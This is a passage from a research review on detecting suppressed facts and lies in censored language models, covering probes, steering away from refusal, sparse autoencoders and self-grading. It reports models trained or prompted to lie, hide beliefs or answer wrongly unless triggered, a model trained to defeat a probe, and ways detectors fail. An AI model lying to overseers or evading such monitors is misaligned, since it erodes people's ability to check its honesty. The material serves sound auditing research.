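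If so, asking the same direct question more often, or searching the activations more carefully while the model answers it, may reveal little. A better approach is to set a task that the model can't do properly without the fact. The gender model's advice revealed the fact in this way.

A tester could do something similar with censored facts by asking, for example, how old someone born on the day of the Tiananmen Square killings was when Liu Xiaobo won the Nobel Prize. The model would need the dates of both events to work out the correct answer, 21, and a stock paragraph about stability would not contain it. The tester would need many such questions, along with equally difficult ones about neutral events.

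The model might still recognise the subject and refuse. The tester could make this less likely by describing the event without its usual name, or by placing the question in a longer task, such as correcting the dates in a student's timeline. If the model corrected neutral errors but not sensitive ones, that would suggest evasion, provided that a reference model corrected both kinds equally well.

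A model could answer a list experiment without recalling the suppressed fact, by rejecting the sensitive statement on its wording alone. The paired true and false statements proposed earlier help guard against this.

Like list experiments, these tasks test only for facts the tester already knows. Open-ended elicitation can turn up other facts, but the answers may also include an invented person, such as "Liu Xiaoyu", and the tester would have no independent way to tell that the person isn't real.

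## Reading suppressed knowledge from internal activations

An auditor who can run a model on their own computer can look for a fact in its activations even if the model never states it. Most attempts to do this with censored models have detected only whether a question is about a sensitive topic.

### How a linear probe works

To build a linear probe, a researcher writes two groups of prompts that differ in some property. Frank used 24 questions on subjects censored in China and 24 matching questions on other subjects. The researcher then runs each prompt through the model and saves the activations at one layer, usually at the last token, because only that position has received information from the whole prompt. In Qwen3-8B, this gives 4,096 numbers per prompt.

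The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If the total is above a threshold, the probe classifies the prompt as sensitive. Frank chose the weights by ridge regression:

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy.

Here X has one row of activations for each prompt, y contains the correct labels, and I is the identity matrix. The constant λ, which Frank set to 1, discourages large weights. Fitting the probe does not change the model itself.

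The researcher then tests the probe on prompts it was not fitted on. The strictest test holds out a whole topic. For example, a researcher could fit the probe on questions about Tibet, Xinjiang, Xi Jinping, Hong Kong and Covid-19, then test it on questions about Tiananmen.

Skipping this test can make a probe look far better than it is. Frank's probes correctly classified all 48 prompts at every layer tested in all nine models, but he had fitted them to those same prompts. Each fit has about 4,000 weights and only 48 equations, so some set of weights will reproduce any labels unless one prompt's activations are an exact combination of the others'.

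Frank confirmed this with two controls on Qwen3-8B. In the first, probes trained to distinguish food from technology, science from history, and geography from music also scored 100%. In the second, probes trained on the political prompts with randomly shuffled labels scored 100% at every layer from the third onward.

Cross-validation repeatedly fits a probe to some of the prompts and tests it on the rest. Under this test, accuracy with shuffled labels fell to about 50%, the same as guessing. With the true labels, it was 73–100% across eight models. When Frank held out whole topics, accuracy was 94–100% at each model's best layer.

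These scores come from few prompts. For example, a probe that misclassified only one of eight Xinjiang questions would score 97.9%, the same as Qwen3-8B's score. Frank also chose the best layer after seeing the results, which made little difference for most models but a large difference for two.

### A sensitive topic is not a suppressed fact

Frank's held-out scores show that the models encode something common to questions about Tiananmen, Tibet and Hong Kong, but not that they encode facts about what happened there. A model could pass the same test even if its training data mentioned Tiananmen only in political news and included no account of the killings.

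The scores do not show censorship either. The table compares four of the models. The middle layers are between 40% and 75% of the model's depth. The last column is the official-line score for the models' Chinese answers, where 5 is pure propaganda.

| Model | Held-out topics, best layer | Held-out topics, average of middle layers | Official-line score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 98.3% | 5.00 |
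| Qwen3-8B | 97.9% | 96.7% | 4.83 |
| Phi-4-mini | 99.0% | 83.3% | 1.83 |
| GLM-4-9B | 94.8% | 78.8% | 1.08 |

At the best layer, the probe works as well on Phi-4-mini, an American model from Microsoft, as on the Qwen models. But in the middle layers, the two heavily censored models differ from the others. Censorship training may make a model encode the topic more consistently, but four models are too few to tell.

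Detecting topics can still help an auditor decide where to look. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) finds topics that post-training has treated specially by finetuning the model from before post-training until its activations on harmless text match those of the finished model, then looking for prompts on which the two models' activations still differ. For Qwen2.5, prompts on subjects sensitive in China produced the largest differences. For a pair of Llama-2 models, the same prompts produced smaller differences than harmless text did on average. The method does not depend on refusals, so it could flag a topic on which a model always repeats the official position, but it does not reveal what the model knows about that topic.

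### Telling true statements from false ones

A probe for the fact itself has to distinguish true statements from false ones on the same topic. Its result is valid only if the labels are correct, the fact is active in the model when the researcher reads the activations, and the probe tracks truth rather than something correlated with it.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, showed that the last condition fails easily. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's truth probe using LLaMA 30b, an early model from Meta. They trained the probe on labelled statements about subjects such as animals and cities, for example "Tripoli is a city in Libya", and tested it on a subject left out of training. When that subject was scientific facts, the probe was right 81–83% of the time, depending on the layer.

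Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the scientific statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to 37–41%, which is worse than guessing. A probe that ignored the negation would have scored about 18%, so this one seems to have missed it much of the time. They then added the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the data used to fit the probe, but accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 53–60%.

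Official accounts of censored facts often take the form of denials, so a probe that missed negation might rate both "There are restrictions on Tibetan Buddhist practice" and "There are no restrictions on Tibetan Buddhist practice" as true. Training the probe on more varied statements would probably help, as Levinstein and Herrmann accept.

With political statements, a probe could also score well by detecting criticism rather than truth, because in a typical set of censored facts the true statements criticise the Chinese government and the false ones defend it. Researchers can avoid this by fitting the probe to neutral facts and including false accusations against the government in the test, such as the Shanghai statement proposed earlier for lists.

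A two-class probe also has to label every statement true or false, even when the model has no information about it. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) proposes a probe with more than two classes. A class for statements the model knows nothing about would be especially useful for censored facts.

### Looking for truth without labels

A probe trained on human labels depends on the labelers' view of what is true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid this by using logic instead of labels. Their method writes out a question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", so that only one version can be true.

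The most obvious difference between the two versions is the last word. To remove it, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each of them, and did the same for the "No" versions. They then fitted a probe that gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", by minimising the average of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term penalizes inconsistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could make it zero by always answering 0.5, so the second term penalizes uncertainty. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

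Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. A result from a model called UnifiedQA is more relevant to evasion. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the one being tested, the model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's stayed at about 83%. The wrong answers had little effect on most of the other models, so those models could not be used for the same test.

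The method does not determine which side of the probe means "true". For simplicity, Burns and colleagues chose whichever side gave the higher accuracy, so this step uses labels even though training the probe does not.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, found a deeper problem, which is that a probe can get a perfect score without tracking what the model knows. Let h be any property of a question that is either 1 or 0, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The probabilities add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so both terms of the loss are zero whatever h is. For example, h could be whether the Chinese government would answer "yes", since a government that asserts something also rejects its negation.

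The proof shows that such probes exist but doesn't show that the fitting procedure will find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested the method on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. They asked whether film reviews were positive and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many probes identified the random word perfectly. In another experiment, the prompt mentioned what a character, Alice, thought of the review, and the probes predicted her opinion.

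In a further version that more closely resembles censorship, the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms, and the model had to infer her answer to each question. On the questions where those views mattered, almost half of the probes predicted Alice's answer. A censored assistant also speaks as a character with predictable views, and a probe fitted without labels could just as easily find those views.

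*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the problem to the method's implicit assumption that truth is the most prominent difference left after subtracting the averages. Levinstein and Herrmann had also found that the method generalised poorly on LLaMA 30b. The method is now mainly of historical interest for auditing, because auditors can usually look up the labels for censored facts, at least for documented events.

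### Recognising the right answer among decoys

Police examiners sometimes use the Concealed Information Test, in which they present a suspect with a true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and look for a stronger bodily response to the true one. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts this test to multiple-choice questions. Its version is the closest published design to a probe for a withheld fact.

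Dingeto starts with questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, and saves the activations at the last token of each option. The probe's direction is

w = average over questions of (activation at the correct option − mean activation at the wrong options).

For a new question, Dingeto multiplies the activations at each option by w, adds up the results, and takes the option with the highest total as the one the model recognises.

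Dingeto told eight models to give wrong answers and used a probe on their internal activations to pick the correct option. The probe was right 70–87% of the time when the models knew the answer and 28–40% when they did not, compared with 25% for guessing. It was also right 85% of the time on a version of Gemma 2 9B fine-tuned to answer wrongly unless the prompt contained a trigger. Cooney and colleagues found that activation-based lie detectors did much worse on trained lying than on prompted lying, but those detectors judge a single answer instead of choosing among several.

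On a yes/no question, a lying model gives the opposite of the truth, so a probe can find the truth by reading the planned answer and reversing it. Dingeto's control for this shortcut, which matters for any probe of this kind, was to fit the probe to honest answers and test it on dishonest ones. A yes/no probe that had scored 98.5% fell to chance. The multiple-choice probe passed this test, where reversal wouldn't work because ruling out the planned wrong answer still leaves three options.

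A low score is harder to interpret, because the probe cannot distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge the model never had. When Dingeto used a technique called unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge from Gemma, the probe's accuracy fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions whose answers the model had never known. Dingeto also succeeded in training a model to defeat the probe.

Nobody appears to have tried this on political censorship, but adapting it would be fairly simple. A tester could fit the direction to neutral questions, which a censored model answers honestly, and then apply it to censored ones. Each question would have four options: the documented fact, the official account and two invented falsehoods. With 30 such questions, random guessing would give 13 or more correct answers about 2% of the time.

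The tester would still need to rule out other explanations for a high score. Questions about crackdowns that never happened would show whether the probe favours the most critical option. A classifier given only the text of the options would show whether their wording reveals the answer. If the probe instead picked the official account, the model might believe that account, or it might have appeared more often in the training data.

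In *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters*, Sanchez (2026) did study censored facts, but ranked the answers by the model's token probabilities. Sanchez wrote 31 true statements on subjects such as Tiananmen and Xinjiang, paired each with false, official-sounding alternatives, and checked which had the highest probability under Qwen3-8B-Base. The true statement ranked first for 8 of 9 neutral facts but only 6 of 22 more pointed ones.

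Sanchez concludes that the model suppresses the same knowledge when the framing becomes more provocative. But the statements at each level of provocation describe different facts. The neutral statement about Tiananmen is that the government sent troops against protesters, while the provocative one is that China censors discussion of the massacre. The model may know one fact better than the other. The model also had not been post-trained, so its preferences may come from pretraining text.

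Sanchez then trained a small adapter, which adjusts the model's final activations, to prefer the true statement for 15 of the facts. With an adapter, the 8-billion-parameter model preferred the true statement for 11–23% of the facts left out of training, depending on the adapter. Sanchez reports a comparable figure of 6.5% without an adapter, which is hard to reconcile with the same model initially getting 14 of 31 facts right. The adapter could also have learned to prefer criticism of the government, because all the false alternatives favoured the government.

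### Removing a direction

A probe can pick up information that the model never uses. To find out whether a direction affects the answer, researchers can change it and see what the model writes. Frank took the difference between the average activations on sensitive and ordinary questions, scaled it to a unit vector v, and subtracted it from the activations h as the model answered:

h′ = h − α(h · v)v.

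At α = 1, this removes only the component of h along v, which is strict ablation. In his experiments on Qwen3-8B, Frank used values from 2 to 20. A value of 2 reverses the component, and a value of 8 also makes it seven times as large. These interventions therefore push the model away from the topic instead of only removing the topic from its activations.

Frank reports that the intervention removed censorship and produced accurate answers in three of four models: GLM-4-9B, Phi-4-mini and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The fourth, Qwen3-8B, mostly gave made-up answers. Human raters classified the answers.

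| Type of answer | Three models, no change (32 answers) | Three models, direction subtracted (32 answers) | Qwen3-8B, direction subtracted (96 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 47% | 53% | 1% |
| Partly factual | 16% | 22% | 0% |
| Evasive | 19% | 13% | 1% |
| Invented or generic | 16% | 13% | 72% |

The improvement in the three models is small. Accurate and partly factual answers together rose from 20 to 24 out of 32, which could easily be chance. The models already answered most of the questions reasonably well before the intervention, and Phi-4-mini is not a Chinese model. The result shows that the intervention did little damage, but is weak evidence that it released suppressed facts.

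Qwen3-8B replaced Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor, and the Hundred Flowers political campaign in 1950s China with the Battle of Waterloo. About 59% of its answers had the wrong event or date, and most of the others in the 72% were generic filler. Frank suggests that this model stores facts about the topic together with the signal to censor it.

The way Frank calculated the direction offers a simpler explanation. The difference between questions about Tiananmen and questions about other things includes the subject matter itself, so pushing strongly against that direction could make the model lose track of what the question was about. By contrast, in tests by Casademunt and colleagues, removing a refusal direction made the larger Qwen3-32B more truthful. When Frank tried a refusal direction on Qwen3-8B, none of the 48 answers described a wrong event, but none was fully accurate, and 35% were still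 refusals.

Frank's evidence on refusals is also mixed. Subtracting sentiment, formality or random directions changed refusal rates by at most 8.3 percentage points, so disturbing the activations is not enough to remove refusals. Subtracting a direction calculated from Tiananmen questions eliminated refusals on that topic in Qwen3-8B, but one calculated from eight topics reduced refusals only from about 24% to 18%. Frank repeated the Tiananmen experiment with separate questions for choosing α and for testing, but the model answered all the test questions even without the intervention, so the experiment could not show whether the intervention removes refusals.

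Directions did not transfer between models. The political direction from Qwen3-8B had a cosine similarity of 0.004 with the one from GLM-4-9B, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. Using the Qwen direction on GLM changed the number of refusals from 5 to 4 out of 48. The two models may still represent politics similarly, because separately trained models have no shared coordinate system, and even identical concepts would usually look unrelated when compared this way. An auditor therefore has to calculate a new direction for each model.

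### Steering away from refusal

García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, calculated a refusal direction from the model's behaviour instead of the prompt's topic. They had another language model judge whether each answer was a refusal, counting deflections and answers that repeated the official line as refusals. They compared the activations on prompts the model refused with those on prompts it answered normally, and gave less weight to directions in which activations on the normally answered prompts varied a lot. While the model generated its answer, they pushed its activations slightly away from refusal at several layers.

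On 340 sensitive questions about Chinese politics, this reduced refusals by Qwen3-Next-80B, one of Alibaba's larger models, from 92% to 24%. The model still refused 99% of harmful requests. Two models with 4 billion parameters also refused far fewer political questions, but their refusals of harmful requests fell too, from 99% to 55% in one model and from 98% to 78% in the other. García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that small models represent both kinds of refusal in much the same way.

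The direction still partly reflects the topic, because the prompts that led to refusals were mostly political. When García-Ferrero and colleagues used it to steer the large model toward refusal, the model refused up to 72% of questions about politics elsewhere in the world, compared with 25% normally, while refusals of general prompts rose only modestly.

They did not check whether the new answers were true, so some may have been made up or may have repeated the official line in a form the judge did not recognise. Casademunt and colleagues did check the facts when they steered models towards accuracy. The smaller Qwen model still missed most of them. Sanchez tried 30 combinations of layer and strength on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, but none corrected any of five facts about subjects such as content moderation.

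### Searching without a candidate answer

Sparse autoencoders need no labels, so they might in principle reveal facts that the auditor had not thought of. They had helped Cywiński and colleagues find some planted secrets, but Casademunt and colleagues tried them on censored models and found no evidence that they worked.

They trained an autoencoder with about 65,000 features on the middle layer, using web text and chat conversations. For each censored question, they began the model's reply with a restatement of the question and recorded which features were active. They ranked the features by

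(average activation in the reply − usual activation) × log(1 ÷ how often the feature is active),

which favours features that are unusually strong and rarely active. To work out what each feature meant, they looked at other text that activated it, after removing passages with keywords about sensitive Chinese topics. Otherwise, the autoencoder could have served as a search engine for documents that state the facts.

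Most of the features corresponded to words in the prompt, but a few seemed to add information. For example, a question about how Falun Gong practitioners abroad organise protests activated a feature for handing out leaflets, which they often do. Most protesters do this too, so the feature could reflect a general association with protests. Casademunt and colleagues do not rule out better results on future models.

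Features for the official line seem easier to find. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used a related method to compare the features of two models and found some for pro-government narratives that only Qwen3-8B had. Strengthening them made the model produce those narratives in reply to "What's on your mind?" These features affect what the model says about a topic, but they do not contain the facts it leaves out.

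The facts may not have been active when Casademunt and colleagues looked for them. As Cywiński and colleagues suggested, a model can evade a question without recalling the answer. The activations also came from tokens that only restated the question, and the model did not need the answer until the restatement ended, if at all.

Dingeto's method partly avoids this problem because the model only has to recognise the fact among the options, but the auditor must supply the right answer.

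## Detecting false answers by questioning the model and by probes

An auditor does not need to know the correct answer to use a lie detector, because the detector classifies an answer that the model has already given. The auditor could therefore use it on topics for which nobody has compiled the facts.

### What counts as a lie

Most researchers in this field say that a model lies when it asserts something it believes to be false, so a model that sincerely repeats the official line isn't lying. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest in this sense.

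Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, point out that a lie detector scores only assertions. Even a perfect one would therefore not flag a refusal, or an answer that omits the important facts but says nothing false.

"I don't know" is a claim about the model itself, so it is a lie if the model does know. An auditor can also turn an omission into a claim by asking whether the answer left out anything important. If the model answers no, the detector can judge that answer.

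To test a detector, researchers need answers they know are lies. Hopkins and colleagues asked models a question neutrally, asked it again under pressure, and treated contradictions as possible lies. They then had GPT-5 review each case with full information about how it arose, and the review changed about a quarter of the labels. If the new labels are right, a perfect detector would have appeared wrong about a quarter of the time on the old ones.

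### Asking the model about its answer

In an early method from 2023, Pacchiardi and colleagues followed a model's answer with 50 unrelated yes/no questions. They recorded how much more probable "yes" was than "no" for each question, and trained a logistic classifier to recognise the patterns that follow a lie. The method can work only if lying affects the model's later answers.

Researchers often score such detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a detector below 0.5 tends to score honest answers higher than lies. Cooney and colleagues report that the detector based on unrelated questions originally achieved 0.76 on lies told in pursuit of a goal.

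Cooney and colleagues retested the method and measured its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it flagged and the share of honest answers it did not flag. It scored 85% when a prompt told models to lie, but only 50%, no better than guessing, on models trained to lie. Training may not be the only cause of the failure, because the method also did badly when a prompt told a model to hide the user's gender. A censored model states the official position in its usual assistant style, so its later answers may show no change for this method to detect.

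Testers can also ask the model about its answer directly. In confession, they continue the conversation and ask the model whether its last answer was false. In grading, they start a new conversation, present the question and answer as another model's work, and ask whether the answer is accurate.

Hopkins and colleagues compared similar approaches on models from several families. Asking whether "the assistant" had lied generally worked better than asking "did you lie?" They suggest that a model playing a role may avoid breaking character when asked about itself. Alternatively, the model may have no access to the reasons for its own answer, whereas a grader only has to read the transcript.

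The comparison does not isolate the effect of asking about someone else, though, because the simplest self-report prompt required a single-letter answer, while the third-person prompt let the model write out its reasons and give a score from 1 to 100. Performance also depended on the model's ability. Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98–0.99 with simple prompts, Gemma 3 27B ranged from 0.46 to 0.80 depending on the prompt and type of lie, and smaller models were close to chance.

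Anthropic found in 2025 that asking a model to classify its own statements was hard to improve on. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025* reports that this method achieved an AUROC of 0.82 across 32 models with different forms of dishonesty. The best method Anthropic tried, which first fine-tuned the grader to be honest, achieved 0.88.

### Results on censored Qwen models

Casademunt and colleagues tested confession, grading and a probe on the ordinary answers that their two Qwen models gave to the 90 censored questions. They labelled an answer truthful if its honesty score was above 50, it stated more than half of the reference facts and it contradicted none. They labelled it untruthful if its honesty score was 50 or less and it stated at most half of the facts.

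Casademunt and colleagues excluded intermediate answers, such as an accurate answer that covered only 40% of the facts or a good answer with one contradiction, which they considered ambiguous even for human raters. Excluding these answers makes the task easier than the one an auditor faces, but the researchers report that other definitions, including one that kept every answer, gave similar overall results.

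An answer that these labels mark as untruthful is not always a lie. It can be marked untruthful for leaving out enough, even if it contradicts no fact. It can also be false because the model doesn't know the correct answer, since the labels depend on the reference facts and not on what the model believes.

The table gives each method's balanced accuracy and the share of answers it flagged. The reference model, GPT-4.1-mini, shows how well an uncensored grader can do, though it has an advantage because it supplied the reference facts.

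| Method | Qwen3-32B: untruthful flagged | Qwen3-32B: truthful flagged | Qwen3-32B: balanced accuracy | Qwen3-VL-8B: untruthful flagged | Qwen3-VL-8B: truthful flagged | Qwen3-VL-8B: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini grades | 90% | 6% | 92% | 99% | 6% | 96% |
| Same model grades | 81% | 8% | 86% | 96% | 29% | 83% |
| Same model confesses | 78% | 27% | 75% | 21% | 52% | 34% |
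| Honesty-tuned model grades | 84% | 25% | 80% | 94% | 23% | 86% |
| Honesty-tuned model confesses | 77% | 55% | 61% | 76% | 50% | 63% |
| Probe | 86% | 43% | 71% | 69% | 3% | 83% |

Grading worked well on both models. Qwen3-32B came within six points of the reference model when grading its own answers. The smaller model was 13 points behind, mainly because it flagged many truthful answers as false. It had given so few truthful answers that its false-alarm rates have standard errors of up to 9 points.

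This is some evidence that the models do not simply believe the official line, because a model that did should grade it as accurate. But the grading prompt also covered bias and evasiveness, so a model could reject a paragraph about the government's firm commitment to stability because it sounds like propaganda, without knowing which facts are missing.

Confession produced different errors on the two models. Qwen3-32B admitted fault in untruthful answers almost as often as it flagged them when grading, but it also admitted fault in 27% of its truthful answers. The smaller model confessed more often to truthful answers (52%) than to untruthful ones (21%).

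The wording of the question could explain part of this. The question covered only inaccurate or biased statements, so a model that had left things out could truthfully say it had made none. That doesn't explain why the smaller model labeled its truthful answers inaccurate or biased. Its censorship training may have made it return to the official line when the user asked again. A tester could check this by asking the same question after truthful answers on neutral topics. If the model rejected those answers just as often, the question itself would be prompting it to admit to errors it hadn't made.

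Fine-tuning the models for honesty helped little. Qwen3-32B became a worse grader because it flagged three times as many truthful answers as before. The smaller model gained less than three points, which is within the margin of error.

Flags are also less useful when untruthful answers are rarer. If 100 out of 1,000 answers are untruthful, Qwen3-32B's grading would correctly flag about 81 of them and wrongly flag about 75 truthful ones, so around half of the flags would be right. With confession, about a quarter of the flags would be right. An auditor who only wants to estimate the overall share of untruthful answers can correct for these error rates, as with AI judges, but still can't tell which flags are wrong.

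### The probe on the Qwen models

Casademunt and colleagues trained their probe on 306 pairs of conversations unrelated to China. The assistant made the same statement in both conversations of a pair, for example that the blue whale is the largest mammal, but the user had asked for accurate information in one and false information in the other. Running the trained probe takes much less compute than running a grader, because the probe only reads activations, while a grader may write a long response about each answer.

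The probe matched grading on the smaller model but was 15 points worse on Qwen3-32B. Its threshold was set to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions, but it flagged 43% of Qwen3-32B's truthful answers about censored topics. Something about the topic or how the model discusses it apparently raised the probe's score even when the answer was true.

Casademunt and colleagues see the probes' success as further evidence that the models represent the truth of their censored statements. Their validation results make this less convincing. On TruthfulQA, a set of general questions with correct and incorrect answers, the same probes had AUROCs of 0.61 for Qwen3-32B and 0.53 for the smaller model. Because the probes barely distinguish true from false answers to general questions, they may be detecting something other than truth in the censored statements.

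The probe's training data puts the same statement in two conversations with different instructions, so the probe can learn only how the instruction affects the model's activations. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, studied such probes on Gemma 2 9B and concluded that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than particular content. They trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and ways of combining tokens. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.5% for the choice of facts.

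They then tested whether a probe works better when its instructions match the kind of deception it is meant to detect. Across ten test datasets, a probe with generic instructions averaged an AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative averaged 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. The largest gain was on questions from Ren and colleagues' benchmark, where using instructions about lying under pressure raised the score from 0.374 to 0.697.

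The 0.797 figure is too optimistic for an auditor, because Natarajan and colleagues chose each probe after seeing its results on the test data. Their experiments on synthetic data suggest that matching can also work when the auditor knows the type of deception in advance. They wrote instructions for evasion, concealment and partial truth, which would be sensible starting points for a probe aimed at censorship.

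### Lies unlike the training examples

Probes detect new kinds of lie poorly on Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open-weight models. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) report that probes trained on pairs of instructions were near chance on most of the benchmark's seven datasets when the threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary answers. A language model that read the transcript did best overall.

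The hardest dataset is also the one most like censorship. Its models say they don't know the answer to a hazardous question, although they have shown elsewhere that they do. Nothing in the transcript reveals the lie. On Llama 3.3 70B, the benchmark's probe had an AUROC of 0.12, so it usually ranked honest answers as more suspicious than lies.

Al Zami and colleagues trained a similar probe on a deeper layer, which raised the AUROC to 0.94. But at the benchmark's threshold, this probe flagged none of the 139 lies. The high AUROC also doesn't show that the probe detected lying, because 125 of the lies were statements such as "I do not know the answer", compared with only 135 of the 2,000 honest responses. Flagging every such statement gives an AUROC of 0.92 without using the activations.

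To remove this shortcut, they compared 78 lies and 112 honest responses from Llama that all used the same sentence. They tested two directions in the activations, neither of which requires examples labelled as lies. A persona direction is the difference between the model's average activations when it plays deceptive characters and when it plays honest ones. A knowledge direction comes from comparing 60 questions the model can answer with 60 that nobody can, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. The researchers wrote the same "I don't know" replies after both sets of questions, so the replies could not distinguish the two sets.

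The table gives AUROCs on responses with the same wording. The last column is the score that only 2.5% of random directions exceeded.

| Model | Best persona direction | Knowledge direction | Upper limit for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

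On Llama, the persona directions did no better than a good random direction once the wording was the same. The knowledge direction did better on Llama and Mistral but barely exceeded the limit on Qwen. Gemma's result is based on only 34 lies, which share an opening sentence but may differ after that.

Even on Llama and Mistral, the knowledge direction may not detect knowledge. The lies and the honest responses come from different questions, so the direction could be detecting some other difference between questions the model can and can't answer. An ordinary probe trained on the same layer did about equally well on Llama.

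The idea could still be useful for censored topics, because the tester writes the "I don't know" instead of waiting for the model to say it. An auditor could place that reply after questions about real censored events and after equally detailed questions about invented ones, then compare the scores. The weak result on Qwen is discouraging, since many of the models auditors want to test are Qwen models. Persona directions also do worse on Qwen. The main one averaged 0.90 across five kinds of lie from Llama but 0.44 on Qwen's lies, even though it was built without examples specific to either model's lies.

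More training doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar lies. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to recognise their own lies, which raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training. On other types it was 0.70–0.75, barely better than asking a model without this fine-tuning. Detectors transferred between similar settings, such as two in which the model pretended to lack an ability, but not from factual lies to role-play. They seem to have learned the features of each setting rather than features the lies share.

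Developers train censored models to evade, so lies that come from training are especially relevant. Cooney and colleagues built 13 models that wrote their hidden beliefs in their reasoning and denied them in their answers. A probe trained on pairs of instructions fell from 85% balanced accuracy on prompted lying to 52% on these models. Another probe, which reads the activations while the model answers "did you lie in the last message?", fell from 81% to 65%. This second probe still scored 85% when a prompt made a model hide the user's gender, so the fine-tuning probably caused the drop.

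A language model that read the reasoning scored 82%. This score overstates how well the method would do elsewhere, because Cooney and colleagues kept only training examples whose reasoning revealed the belief. Reading the reasoning might not help at all with DeepSeek-R1, which skips its reasoning on many censored questions.

Reported accuracy can also depend on details that are easy to get wrong. An earlier study reported that probes trained on instruction pairs caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers. When Cooney and colleagues corrected an error in how the published code set the threshold, the share of lies caught fell to 73%.

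Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection contest in 2026, tested detectors on data the entrants had not seen. In EleutherAI's *Aletheia Retrospective*, one team reports that each of its five probes significantly reversed on at least one unfamiliar dataset, scoring honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Al Zami and colleagues say that the winner among methods using model internals relied on the suspect model's own judgment of its transcript. Their detector would have come 16th of 30 on the eight datasets they could read.

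EleutherAI also found it useful to have a separate model judge the answers, using the judge's knowledge as a stand-in for the suspect's. This would work on censored topics if the judge knew the facts. But only the suspect model's own grading gives evidence of its beliefs. The judge would be checking accuracy, so it would flag a sincere mistake as readily as a lie.

Access to a model's internals still helps detect lies. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained lie detectors on data from Liars' Bench with different amounts of access. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output helped most, while more data and larger probes helped modestly. Additional layers did not always help detect types of lie missing from the training data.

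### Why the official line is a hard case

Von Klinski and colleagues studied what probes detect when they fail to detect truth. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, each answering the same questions both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. A human checked that every assistant answer was correct and that every character's answer contradicted it.

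They tested eight earlier probes. Most separated true answers from false ones well on Llama 3.3 70B, with AUROCs of 0.86–0.94. But only the false answers followed an instruction to play a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. They therefore retested the probes with both kinds of answer placed after the instruction.

They also built three tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it:

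- **Likelihood:** earlier examples in the conversation reward wrong answers, which makes the false answer more probable than the true one.
- **Persona belief:** the model plays someone who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but whom the prompt does not require to say so.
- **Compliance:** only the false answer follows a formatting instruction, as in the test mentioned earlier.

The table shows results for four of the earlier probes and for a new one that von Klinski and colleagues trained.

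| What the probe learned from | Separate instructions | Same character instruction | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One statement after honest and dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Answers to "did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
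| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An official-line answer can mislead a probe in three ways. It is often the most probable answer because the developer trained the model to give it, it complies with that training, and it is what the assistant character is supposed to believe. A probe that relies on any of these signs will tend to classify the official line as honest. It may also flag a truthful answer as dishonest, because that answer is improbable for the model and breaks the rules it learned.

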